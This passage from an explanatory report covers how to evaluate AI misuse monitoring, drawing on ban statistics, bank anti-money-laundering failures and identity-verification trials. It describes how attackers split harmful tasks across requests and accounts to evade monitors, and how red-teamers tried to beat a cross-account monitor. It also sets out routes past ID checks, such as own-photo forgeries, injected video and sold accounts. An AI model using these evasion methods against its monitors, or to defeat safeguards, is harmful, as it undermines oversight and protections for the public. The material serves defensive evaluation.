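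Reviewers may also disagree because a security consultant can send much the same requests as a criminal, and risk scores do not reliably distinguish the two. Guru and colleagues designed their score so that an inexperienced user who produces a working attack tool by accident still gets points, because the incident deserves attention. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the user broke the rules on purpose. The evaluator can calculate precision twice, counting disputed accounts first as abusive and then as innocent. If the sample of 1,000 flags contained nine clearly abusive accounts and 12 disputed ones, precision would be between 0.9% and 2.1%.

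Some evidence of abuse arrives late. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split their work into tasks that looked innocent. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. A reviewer who saw only one of those sessions might reasonably have called it harmless. The evaluator should fix a date for the labels, then relabel the same sample some months later and report how many labels changed. Until then, recall for recent months will probably look too high.

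### Misuse spread over many requests or accounts

Researchers have begun to measure whether detectors can connect such fragments. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), also published as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, examined single users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5.

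Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose language model, reached an AUC of 0.71 when it judged requests one at a time and 0.86 when it saw up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in a user's history. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on such attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers could still raise the false-positive rate considerably by mixing in harmless requests. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector that reaches 0.86 may still have a precision below 1% on a real service.

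If the attacker uses several accounts, no single history may contain enough evidence. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring* therefore compares accounts. One model scores each request for suspicion, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack. To test this, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic and compared the results with an ordinary monitor that sees one conversation at a time:

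| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

This seeded test uses labels that don't depend on the monitor, and comparing accounts clearly helped. The researchers acknowledge that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and even their harder setting has far more abuse than the illustrative service. Refusing 1.47% of 10 million harmless conversations would mean 147,000 wrong refusals.

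The two percentages also use different units. The 65.8% is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. It does not measure how many abusive accounts were found or how many attacks were stopped.

Six testers then spent two months trying to beat the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused variants of the same attack when they switched accounts. Real attackers may do the same, though those who know about such a monitor have a reason not to.

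### What ban and appeal totals can show

For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Reversals were 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, which is the share of all innocent accounts on the service that were banned. That rate can't be calculated from the published figures because they don't include the number of innocent accounts.

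They don't give the share of bans that were wrong, either. That share would be 0.12% if every wrongly banned user had appealed and Anthropic had decided every appeal correctly. But appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans, and some innocent users may have opened another account or moved to another service instead. If the share of wrong bans among users who didn't appeal was the same as the share of appeals that succeeded, about 47,000 bans would have been wrong instead of 1,700. That estimate could be too high, because innocent users are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, or too low, because reviewers may reject valid appeals.

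If the service had, say, 100 million innocent accounts, 1,700 wrong bans would mean a false-positive rate of 0.0017%, and 47,000 would mean 0.047%. To narrow this range, Anthropic could have different reviewers re-decide a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

The outcome of an appeal also depends on who hears it. The Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body in Dublin that takes complaints about Facebook, TikTok and other platforms, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. Users chose which disputes to bring, so this figure isn't the platforms' error rate.

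Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) has the figures for late 2024. Anthropic added the next set in August 2025 and Anthropic the latest in July 2026. The percentages below follow from its rounded totals:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
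| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest period, and the success rate of appeals tripled. Detection may have become less accurate, or the people deciding appeals may have become more lenient. A wave of automated sign-ups could also have produced millions of bans without any change in serious misuse. Meta expects its count of fake accounts to vary for this sort of reason.

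Anthropic has also changed how it describes the figures. In August 2025 it mentioned only breaches of its usage policy, but editions since January 2026 also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it also changed what it counts, so the rise is poor evidence of how much abuse there is or how accurately it is detected.

OpenAI has published nothing that would allow a direct comparison. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. The nearest equivalent is its reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers only users in the EU. OpenAI says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it may count several actions for one piece of content and that it counts warnings as suspensions.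 Treating the reported suspensions as bans would therefore overstate the number of bans.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, so even the two companies' EU figures describe different things.

### Selection in published cases

Case reports give more detail than totals do, but companies choose which cases to describe. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on romance scammers, fake law firms and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Such reports show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how common each kind is, because they omit undetected cases and may omit many detected ones.

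Even a large collection of banned accounts has this problem. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They used summaries of each account's activity to match the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. Of the users, 560 (67%) had sought help with malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used the model for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into.

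The study includes only accounts that Anthropic detected, banned and knew enough about to identify the techniques used. Each of these conditions can distort the percentages. Suppose that 1,000 users write malware and 1,000 others move through networks, and that the detector catches half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The banned accounts would include 500 malware writers and 100 intruders, so intrusion would look one-fifth as common as malware even though the two were equally common. The need for detail may also distort the percentages, because four in five of the users in the study misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and long programming sessions probably leave more to analyse than a few chat messages.

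Selection can also create or exaggerate a trend. The share of users rated medium risk or higher in the study rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could account for the whole rise. Suppose each period had 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk users, and the detector always caught 40% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 20% of the higher-risk users in the first period and 51% in the second, their share of the banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in who was misusing the model.

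Guru and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because users increasingly asked for the kind of help an attacker needs once inside a network. But that evidence comes from the same 832 accounts. A better check would be to run the later detector on any conversations the developer still has from the first period and see whether it finds higher-risk users that the earlier detector missed.

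## What bank transaction monitoring teaches about testing detection

Like AI developers, banks have to find a few offenders among millions of customers, and they have been testing their detectors for much longer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on preventing harm from advanced AI, calls misuse monitoring in AI a nascent field and lists the prevention of financial crime, including money laundering, among the fields with more mature methods. Several of the banks' tests would work on AI accounts with little change, and some of the best-documented failures come from banks that stopped running those tests.

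### How banks look for money laundering

Money laundering is moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate. A US bank first has to understand what each customer does and why they want an account, so that it can build a risk profile. Daily cash deposits may be normal for a restaurant but would need explaining if a retired teacher made them.

Software then checks transactions against "scenarios", rules such as a limit on the total that a customer may transfer in five days. Some banks also use models that learn patterns from data. A match raises an alert, and an analyst reviews it and decides whether to investigate further or file a suspicious activity report (SAR), according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in its case against TD Bank. SARs go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes them available to investigators. FinCEN's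 *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), from the same case, says that a bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) records a suspicion, and a bank can file one without proving a crime. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026), a paper on AI in financial surveillance, adds that suspicious behaviour often has no stable definition in advance, and that what counts as suspicious shifts as models and data change. SARs are therefore weak ground truth for testing a detector, much like bans that nobody has reviewed independently.

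### Sampling on both sides of the alert threshold

Banks can investigate a sample of cases just above the alert threshold and another just below it. Open Exam Prep's *Model Risk Management and Tuning* (2026), a study guide for compliance staff, calls this above-the-line and below-the-line testing. If nearly all the cases just above the line are innocent, the threshold may be too low. If many of the cases just below the line deserve a report, the threshold is too high.

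U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, capped its alerts based on how many its staff could handle, and tested the cap by investigating a limited number of transactions beyond it. In these tests, the bank regularly found that it should have filed reports on more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes on as many as 80%, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a 2018 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Employees asked for lower thresholds and more resources, but the bank stopped the testing instead.

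The stratified sample described earlier included AI accounts just below the threshold, and reviewers can also use such a sample to estimate how much more review a lower threshold would require. Suppose a developer flags accounts with a risk score of 80 or more, and another 10,000 accounts score between 75 and 80. Reviewers read 200 of these at random and find three abusive accounts, or 1.5%. Lowering the threshold to 75 would catch about 150 more abusive accounts. At 15 minutes per account, the extra review would take 2,500 hours, or about 17 hours for each abusive account found. But with only three cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 430 abusive accounts, so finding each one could take from 6 to 80 hours.

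### Independent validation and retrospective review

In independent validation, people who did not build a model check how it works and whether it is effective. For an AI developer, the validators would remeasure precision and recall on a sample of accounts they had drawn themselves.

Validation helps only if somebody acts on the findings. In 2018, TD Bank's internal auditors found that the bank was using an outdated list of high-risk countries. In 2020, they found that many reviews of its scenarios had been outstanding since 2017, and the bank had not resolved this a year later. A developer that claims independent validation should therefore publish, or at least show the evaluator, what the validators found and when it fixed each fault.

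US regulators have recently loosened their expectations for how banks test transaction monitoring. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* quotes an earlier expectation that banks periodically test their thresholds and have their monitoring systems independently validated. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) explained how model-risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems. In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own bulletin on that statement. Under the new guidance in the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism for noncompliance. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so AI developers can't simply adopt it as a standard for monitors built on language models.

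In a retrospective review, which banks call a "lookback", a bank searches old records again with better methods. When U.S. Bank did this for the six months before it began to fix its monitoring, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 additional suspicious activity reports (SARs), about one for every 11 alerts. The review directly counted what the old settings missed, except for anything the new settings also missed. FinCEN required TD Bank to hire an independent consultant for a similar review.

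Such a review can greatly change which transactions are labeled suspicious. FinCEN describes a Ponzi scheme that moved more than $300 million through TD Bank between 2018 and 2023. The bank began reporting it after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, but those reports covered only about 1% of the suspicious activity. In 2024, the bank filed a report on about 98% of the transactions. An evaluator who had finalized the labels in 2022 would have counted nearly all of them as legitimate.

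For an AI developer, a lookback would mean running the current detector on last year's conversations, then having reviewers read a random sample of the newly flagged ones. If the developer deletes most conversations after a month, the lookback can cover only the few it kept for some special reason, which are unlikely to be typical.

### TD Bank and the transactions nobody checked

Each of these tests starts from activity that the monitoring system receives. At TD Bank, most transactions never got that far.

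In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Since about 2011, its automated monitoring had left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, and all domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system did not monitor 92% of transactions, which made up 74% of the total value, or about $18.3 trillion. Much of this activity was low-risk, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how much money laundering the bank missed.

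Even where monitoring existed, it could be almost useless. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days, but the limit on personal Zelle activity was $10,000 in 30 days. The Department of Justice said the scenarios captured activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle".

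An evaluator testing the bank's roughly 40 scenarios on the transactions they received would not have found the main fault, however accurate the labels. To include it, the evaluator has to multiply two numbers:

overall recall = share of abuse that reaches the detector × recall on the abuse that reaches it

Here is an illustrative AI service with 100 abusive accounts and a detector that reads only the chat app:

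| Route to the model | Abusive accounts | Accounts the detector reads | Abusive accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40 | All | 36 |
| API | 35 | None | 0 |
| Programming tool | 25 | None | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 36 |

The detector's recall is 90% on seeded cases in the chat app but 36% across the whole service. In practice, the developer wouldn't know the figures in the second column, but it can find out which routes the detector covers without labelling any accounts.

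FinCEN found that TD Bank's internal assessments overstated what its transaction monitoring covered. The 2017 assessment correctly recorded that domestic ACH payments were not monitored. Later assessments listed ACH as covered because the system screened some international ACH payments, a small part of the total. Nobody traced transactions through the system to check. In 2023 and 2024, the bank compared the old system with its planned replacement, which would cover $220 billion more in transactions every month, according to one presentation. FinCEN says the bank began to deal with the gap only after a regulator became aware of it. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's findings.

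A coverage check on an AI service would start with a list of every route to the model, including apps, the API, programming tools, file uploads and resellers. For each route, the developer would compare the number of requests served with the number the monitor scored, then send harmless marked requests and confirm that they appear in the monitor's records. The developer should also compare every alert rule with the product's limits, because a rule that needs 50 suspicious requests in a day can never raise an alert on a plan that allows only 40 a day.

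TD Bank also failed to stop activity that its staff had already noticed, a problem that wider coverage would not have solved. One network moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash that its leader, Da Ying Sze, handed over the counter. One branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Customers also received more than $5 billion in accounts that the bank's investigators had already asked it to close. For AI accounts, the evaluator should measure how long a user keeps access after the decision to ban them.

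### Compliance on paper and results

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, separately assesses whether countries have the required laws and institutions (technical compliance) and whether these achieve their purpose (effectiveness). TD Bank shows why the distinction matters. It had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and some controls, and the Department of Justice accepted that parts of its programme "appeared adequate on paper". An AI developer with a usage policy, a review team and an appeals form has shown roughly as much. To show that these measures are effective, it needs evidence that they find and stop abuse.

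US rules may be moving in this direction. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed reforming banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the proposal separates establishing a programme from implementing it, so that supervisors focus on effectiveness rather than "mere technical compliance". When considering serious action against a bank, FinCEN's director would also weigh whether the bank gives law enforcement highly useful information, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, already made useful information one of its three measures in 2019, according to its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*.

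The available figures on results are poor. The best-known source on false alerts is the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that were false may differ from the 96% this ratio suggests, because several alerts may lead to one report, and some reports begin with a tip from an employee. The survey also covers only large banks, and the institute represents banks that want lighter rules.

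Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs). This probably understates how many reports authorities use, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. But a follow-up doesn't mean the report helped.

Government figures look much better, largely because they measure something else. The ABA Banking Journal reports that more than 87% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal arm recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. For the FBI, the share was 16% to 40%, depending on the crime. These are shares of investigations, not of reports. With 4.7 million SARs filed in fiscal year 2024, every investigation could have a related report even if nobody used most of them. The related report also may not have started the case. Newsworthyish's *The Business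 of Getting Paid*, a secondary source, cites IRS figures showing that 89% of investigations had a linked filing but only about 12% began with one. FinCEN has also claimed effectiveness of over 90%, but the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of financial surveillance, points out that this was the share of surveyed law-enforcement officials who said they valued the data.

The share of criminal proceeds that authorities recover would be a measure closer to the purpose of bank monitoring. Courts and police can count what they confiscate, but they have to guess how much criminals earn in total because most of the crime is unrecorded, and any error in that guess makes the percentage wrong too. Even an accurate percentage wouldn't isolate the effect of bank monitoring, since police also recover money in cases that began without a report from a bank.

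An AI developer that refers cases to the police or to other companies could get a better figure than any of these. It could choose a random sample of its referrals and ask the recipients whether they read each one, whether they already knew about the case, and what they did with it.

### Why counting reports rewards over-reporting

A bank that fails to report a criminal may have to pay a large penalty, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Banks therefore have a reason to file when in doubt, a practice known as defensive reporting. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones*, an article on AI in compliance, one specialist predicts that AI agents will "guarantee" more suspicious activity reports (SARs), though not necessarily better ones. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful activity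 and often left out information that investigators needed. These are practitioners' impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how many reports are defensive.

Judging suspicious activity reports (SARs) by their form doesn't help much. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* argues that the usual quality measures, such as clear writing and complete details, apply when a report is filed, before anyone could know whether it was useful.

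Judging banks by the number of reports they file makes the incentive worse. If one bank files 1,000 reports, of which 100 help an investigator, and a similar bank files 5,000, of which 110 help, the second bank scores five times as high, but investigators have to read 4,000 more reports to find ten more useful ones. The total can also change with the reporting rules, even if the amount of crime stays the same. Doubling the dollar thresholds for reporting would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

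Ban totals have the same weakness. A developer that wants to look strict can ban people on weaker evidence, and each innocent user it bans adds to the total. Low totals aren't reassuring either. TD Bank approved changes to some of its high-risk-country scenarios only if they would reduce the number of false positives or leave it unchanged. This saved on reviews but left suspicious activity unexamined. So the evaluator should ask for precision and coverage along with any total, and check whether the developer changed its threshold for bans during the period.

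### Where the comparison fails

US law requires banks to monitor their customers and report suspicious activity. AI developers have no general duty of this kind, so they mostly decide for themselves what to look for and whom to tell. There is also no equivalent of FinCEN's database, where investigators can find reports on the same person from several banks.

Banks also get more help deciding what to look for. In 2014, for example, FinCEN warned them about funnel accounts, where cash deposited in one region is soon withdrawn in another. Every bank could test its scenarios against that description, whereas the cases AI companies choose to publish don't form a common test set.

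Supervisors can inspect a bank's systems and demand changes, an outside check that most AI developers don't face. The check is imperfect, since U.S. Bank concealed its alert caps from the OCC and TD Bank's gaps lasted more than a decade despite repeated examinations.

AI developers do have one large advantage over banks, because they can often read what the user wants. A bank has to infer a transaction's purpose from the amount, the date and the two parties, whereas a developer may see a user ask for malware and name the intended victim. A reviewer can label that account with more confidence than most bank transactions, although the advantage shrinks when the user splits up the task or could plausibly be a security researcher.

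The developer knows much less about what happens next. A suspicious transfer is often part of the laundering itself, so a lookback can put a dollar figure on what a bank missed, such as the about $670 million that three networks moved through TD Bank. A lookback at an AI company yields a number of accounts and some conversations. Some of those users will have given up and others may have attacked somebody months later. The developer would need information from victims, police or other companies to tell them apart.

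## Testing identity verification against false and borrowed identities

A ban does little to stop a misuser who can quickly verify a new account under another name. Governments have run independent trials of commercial identity checks for several years, and the results give a fair idea of how well the checks detect fake documents and faces. The trials don't cover people who verify an account under their own identity and then hand it to somebody else, which may be the easiest way to get around the checks.

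### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic accepts only physical ID documents, so it refuses photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital IDs. It also refuses student cards and temporary paper documents. People verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has much the same document rules. OpenAI adds that a person can verify only one account or organisation, and that it may block people who attempt several verifications. It may also check a business's details against official registration or tax records. Anyone who fails verification keeps the access they already had.

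Neither company's help page mentions checking an individual's details against government records or gives any error rates. An evaluator would have to get those rates from the company or its vendor, or measure them.

### The steps of a remote check

A remote check can have six steps, though many checks leave some of them out:

1. The user photographs an ID, and software extracts the text and the portrait.
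2. The software looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong font or a pasted photo. Some documents also have a chip that a phone can read and authenticate.
3. The software compares a selfie with the portrait on the document.
4. A liveness test checks that the selfie shows a person in front of the camera, rather than a printout, a mask or a screen. Passive tests analyse an ordinary image, while active ones ask the user to do something, such as blink.
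5. The company looks up the name, date of birth and document number in official or commercial records.
6. The company compares the face, document, device or payment card with those of earlier accounts, including banned ones.

Each step can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a person. For liveness tests, the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures accepted attacks with the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and rejected genuine users with the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). The table's error rates for document checks follow *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

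| Step | Attackers wrongly accepted | Genuine users wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Not applicable | Failure to extract: share of genuine documents the software can't read |
| Authenticity tests | Document false accept rate: share of fakes that pass | Document false reject rate: share of genuine documents that fail |
| Face match | False match rate: share of comparisons between two different people that pass | False non-match rate: share of comparisons of a person with their own portrait that fail |
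| Liveness test | APCER: share of attacks that pass as genuine | BPCER: share of genuine attempts that fail as attacks |
| Database lookup | Share of invented identities that pass | Share of real people whose records are missing or out of date |
| Links to earlier accounts | Share of returning users whom the company fails to link | Share of new users whom it wrongly links to someone else |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the errors in the middle column and raises those in the right-hand column. A vendor that reports only one type of error could have chosen its threshold to make that number look good.

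### Four threats that need different tests

Someone with a forged document may put their own photo on it. The face match and the liveness test will then succeed, because the attacker is the person in the picture. Multiplying the error rates of all the steps therefore understates this attacker's chance of passing. Suppose a system accepts 10% of fake documents, 0.01% of mismatched faces and 3% of liveness attacks. The product is about one in 3.3 million, but an attacker with their own photo on a fake document has a one in ten chance of passing all three steps.

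A synthetic identity belongs to no actual person and is often assembled from real and false personal data. The database lookup is the most important check here, but if it confirms only that an identity number exists, it will accept a real number attached to a false name. Testers can submit synthetic identities, some using details from consenting people, and count how many pass.

An attacker who has somebody else's document also needs that person's face. They might show the camera a photo or a screen (a presentation attack), or bypass the camera and feed manipulated video into the system (an injection attack). A system's success against photos and screens is weak evidence that it will catch injected video, because an injection attack puts no physical object in front of the camera. A European standard for identity checks, ETSI TS 119 461, therefore requires independent tests of injection attacks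 under a separate specification, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). That study tested a phone's motion sensors as an extra check. A phone moves slightly when someone takes a selfie by hand, and this movement may be absent or badly timed when the video is fake. The researchers used simplified stand-ins for attacks, which they say don't amount to a full test under the specification.

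The remaining threat comes from real identities that people lend, sell or lose. Suppose a man verifies an account with his own passport and then sells the login. His document is genuine, his face matches it, he is live on camera and the records confirm his details. Even a system that caught every forgery, synthetic identity and injected video would pass him, because it only checks who is in front of the camera during verification, before the buyer starts using the account.

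Organised groups use real people's identities. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice seized the website Upworksell.com in a case about North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities. A thief who tries to pass an identity check as the victim still has to beat the face match and liveness test, but one who steals the login to an already verified account may not face either.

To test how well it detects lent accounts, a developer could pay volunteers to verify accounts and hand them to testers, then record how many it catches and how soon. A change of device or country might reveal some of them. Asking for another selfie later could catch a sold account, unless the original holder is still willing to help.

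### What independent trials found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of trials, testing document checks, face matching and liveness detection separately. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the first round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. DHS tested 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 genuine state ID cards and 1,000 fakes. It did not publish detailed results but recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%.

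The face-matching trial used 1,633 volunteers. Nine of 16 systems wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users at a setting that would accept one random impostor in 10,000. To test liveness detection, DHS recruited 660 people and made more than 1,200 attacks on 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used printouts or screens, but one missed 88%.

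DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose testing ran from July 2025 to January 2026. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. This is how many systems met at least the threshold:

| Part of the check | Systems tested | Met the threshold for stopping attackers | Met the threshold for accepting genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | 7 | 2 | 3 |
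| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Only one document system met both thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs but accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine card. Microblink says in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that its own system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents. Microblink is advertising its product, but the numbers fit the best of DHS's anonymised entries. It's less clear how varied the documents were. In *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), Microblink gives a total of more than 2,000 from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California.

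Liveness results were better but uneven. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

Face matching did best, with 10 of 16 systems meeting every threshold. The test had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Arun Vemury, who advises DHS on biometrics, suggests in HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says* that face matching may have done best because the US government has tested face recognition independently for decades.

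But evaluators usually measure the false match rate with impostors chosen at random. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against such impostors. An evaluator should use this harder test, because someone choosing among stolen documents can pick one whose owner resembles them.

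The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more liveness products, but under less realistic conditions. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on archived images. Several developers' algorithms detected printouts and screens well, but some types of attack produced high error rates in every algorithm. An average over all attacks could hide these weaknesses, so evaluators should report results for each type separately. Public sources had described all the attacks NIST used, so developers could have prepared for them. An attacker with a new method might do better.

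DHS and NIST tested parts of an identity check, so their results don't measure an attacker's chance of passing a complete check. The tests also ended before anyone used the verified account, which is when lending or selling it would become visible.

### AI-generated documents and faces

The best recent test of AI-assisted fakes covers publicly available models rather than the commercial products that developers buy. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, C and Ramachandra (2026) made 140 fake ID cards with the help of generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They tested nine models on these 560 images and on 136 images of genuine documents.

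At their default settings, the models accepted 24% to 37% of the fakes. GPT-5 accepted 37% and rejected 6% of the genuine documents. When Das and colleagues made the thresholds strict enough to accept only 1% of fakes, every model rejected more than 70% of genuine documents. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since this test. The percentages are also less certain than they would be with 560 independent images, because the test used four photos of each card. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a general-purpose model can check IDs.

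*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) is more reassuring about the fakes themselves. In its experiments, open-source image generators produced documents that looked convincing at first glance but lacked the physical features of real ones. The two studies are compatible, because a missing feature exposes a fake only if the system checks for it.

Criminals also don't need perfect fakes if they can buy many of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers of the website OnlyFake generated about 10,000 or more images of fake IDs, which they could buy in packages of up to 1,000. They could make an image look like a scan or a photo of a card on a table. Das and colleagues put the price at roughly $15 each and describe the documents as AI-generated, although the Department's press release doesn't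 mention AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI require the physical document, which should stop people from uploading an image instead, provided the software can distinguish the two. Evaluators should therefore test printed fakes, fakes shown on a screen and injected images separately.

Testers have trouble getting suitable documents, since real IDs are sensitive and altering them is usually illegal. DHS got its fakes for the Rally through its own investigations laboratory. Other testers can use cards from invented countries, as in *FantasyID* (2025), or synthetic versions of real designs. In *IDSPACE* (2026), Xie, Wang and colleagues released 359,240 synthetic images of ten types of European ID. They adjusted the images until fraud detectors produced similar outputs for synthetic and real documents, which matters more for testing than visual similarity. Das and colleagues warn that most public collections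 contain mock-ups without genuine security features. A detector may do well on these mock-ups by learning their quirks, so a developer should confirm the results on at least some real documents.

### When an attacker can try again

Trials usually report errors per attempt, but a remote attacker can try repeatedly, cheaply and in private, as *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out. If each attempt has a chance *p* of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is:

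1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a system accepts 5% of attacks. An attacker who makes three attempts has a 14% chance of passing at least once, and one who makes ten has a 40% chance.

The attempts may not be independent. If the software always spots the same fault in a fake passport, submitting it ten times is no better than submitting it once. An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better than 40%. So testers should be able to retry as often as a real user could, and the evaluator should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of testers who eventually pass.

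Companies set different limits on retries. Anthropic gives users several attempts and then a form for contacting support. OpenAI says it can't manually override a result, and that its notice to the user will explain whether they can retry or appeal. On OpenAI's community forum, a user called ryanlldridge wrote that the company rejected a screen capture of an ID and then made verification unavailable to the organisation. A limit this strict slows attackers but also locks out legitimate users who make a mistake.

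A limit on verification attempts per account doesn't help much if an attacker can open ten accounts and try once on each. The evaluator should check whether the developer connects attempts that share a face, document or device.

### Cost per usable verified account

A single summary measure lets evaluators compare routes as different as forging a passport and paying a friend:

cost per usable verified account = total spent on attempts ÷ number of accounts that pass and remain usable for a set period

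The spending should include fees, documents and paid work, and the evaluator should report waiting time separately. The period should be long enough for the misuse in question. An account that lasts one day may be enough for a quick hacking task but not for a biological project that takes months.

Here is an illustrative comparison with a period of 30 days:

| Route | Cost per attempt | Attempts that pass | Verified accounts that last 30 days | Cost per usable account |
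|---|---|---|---|---|
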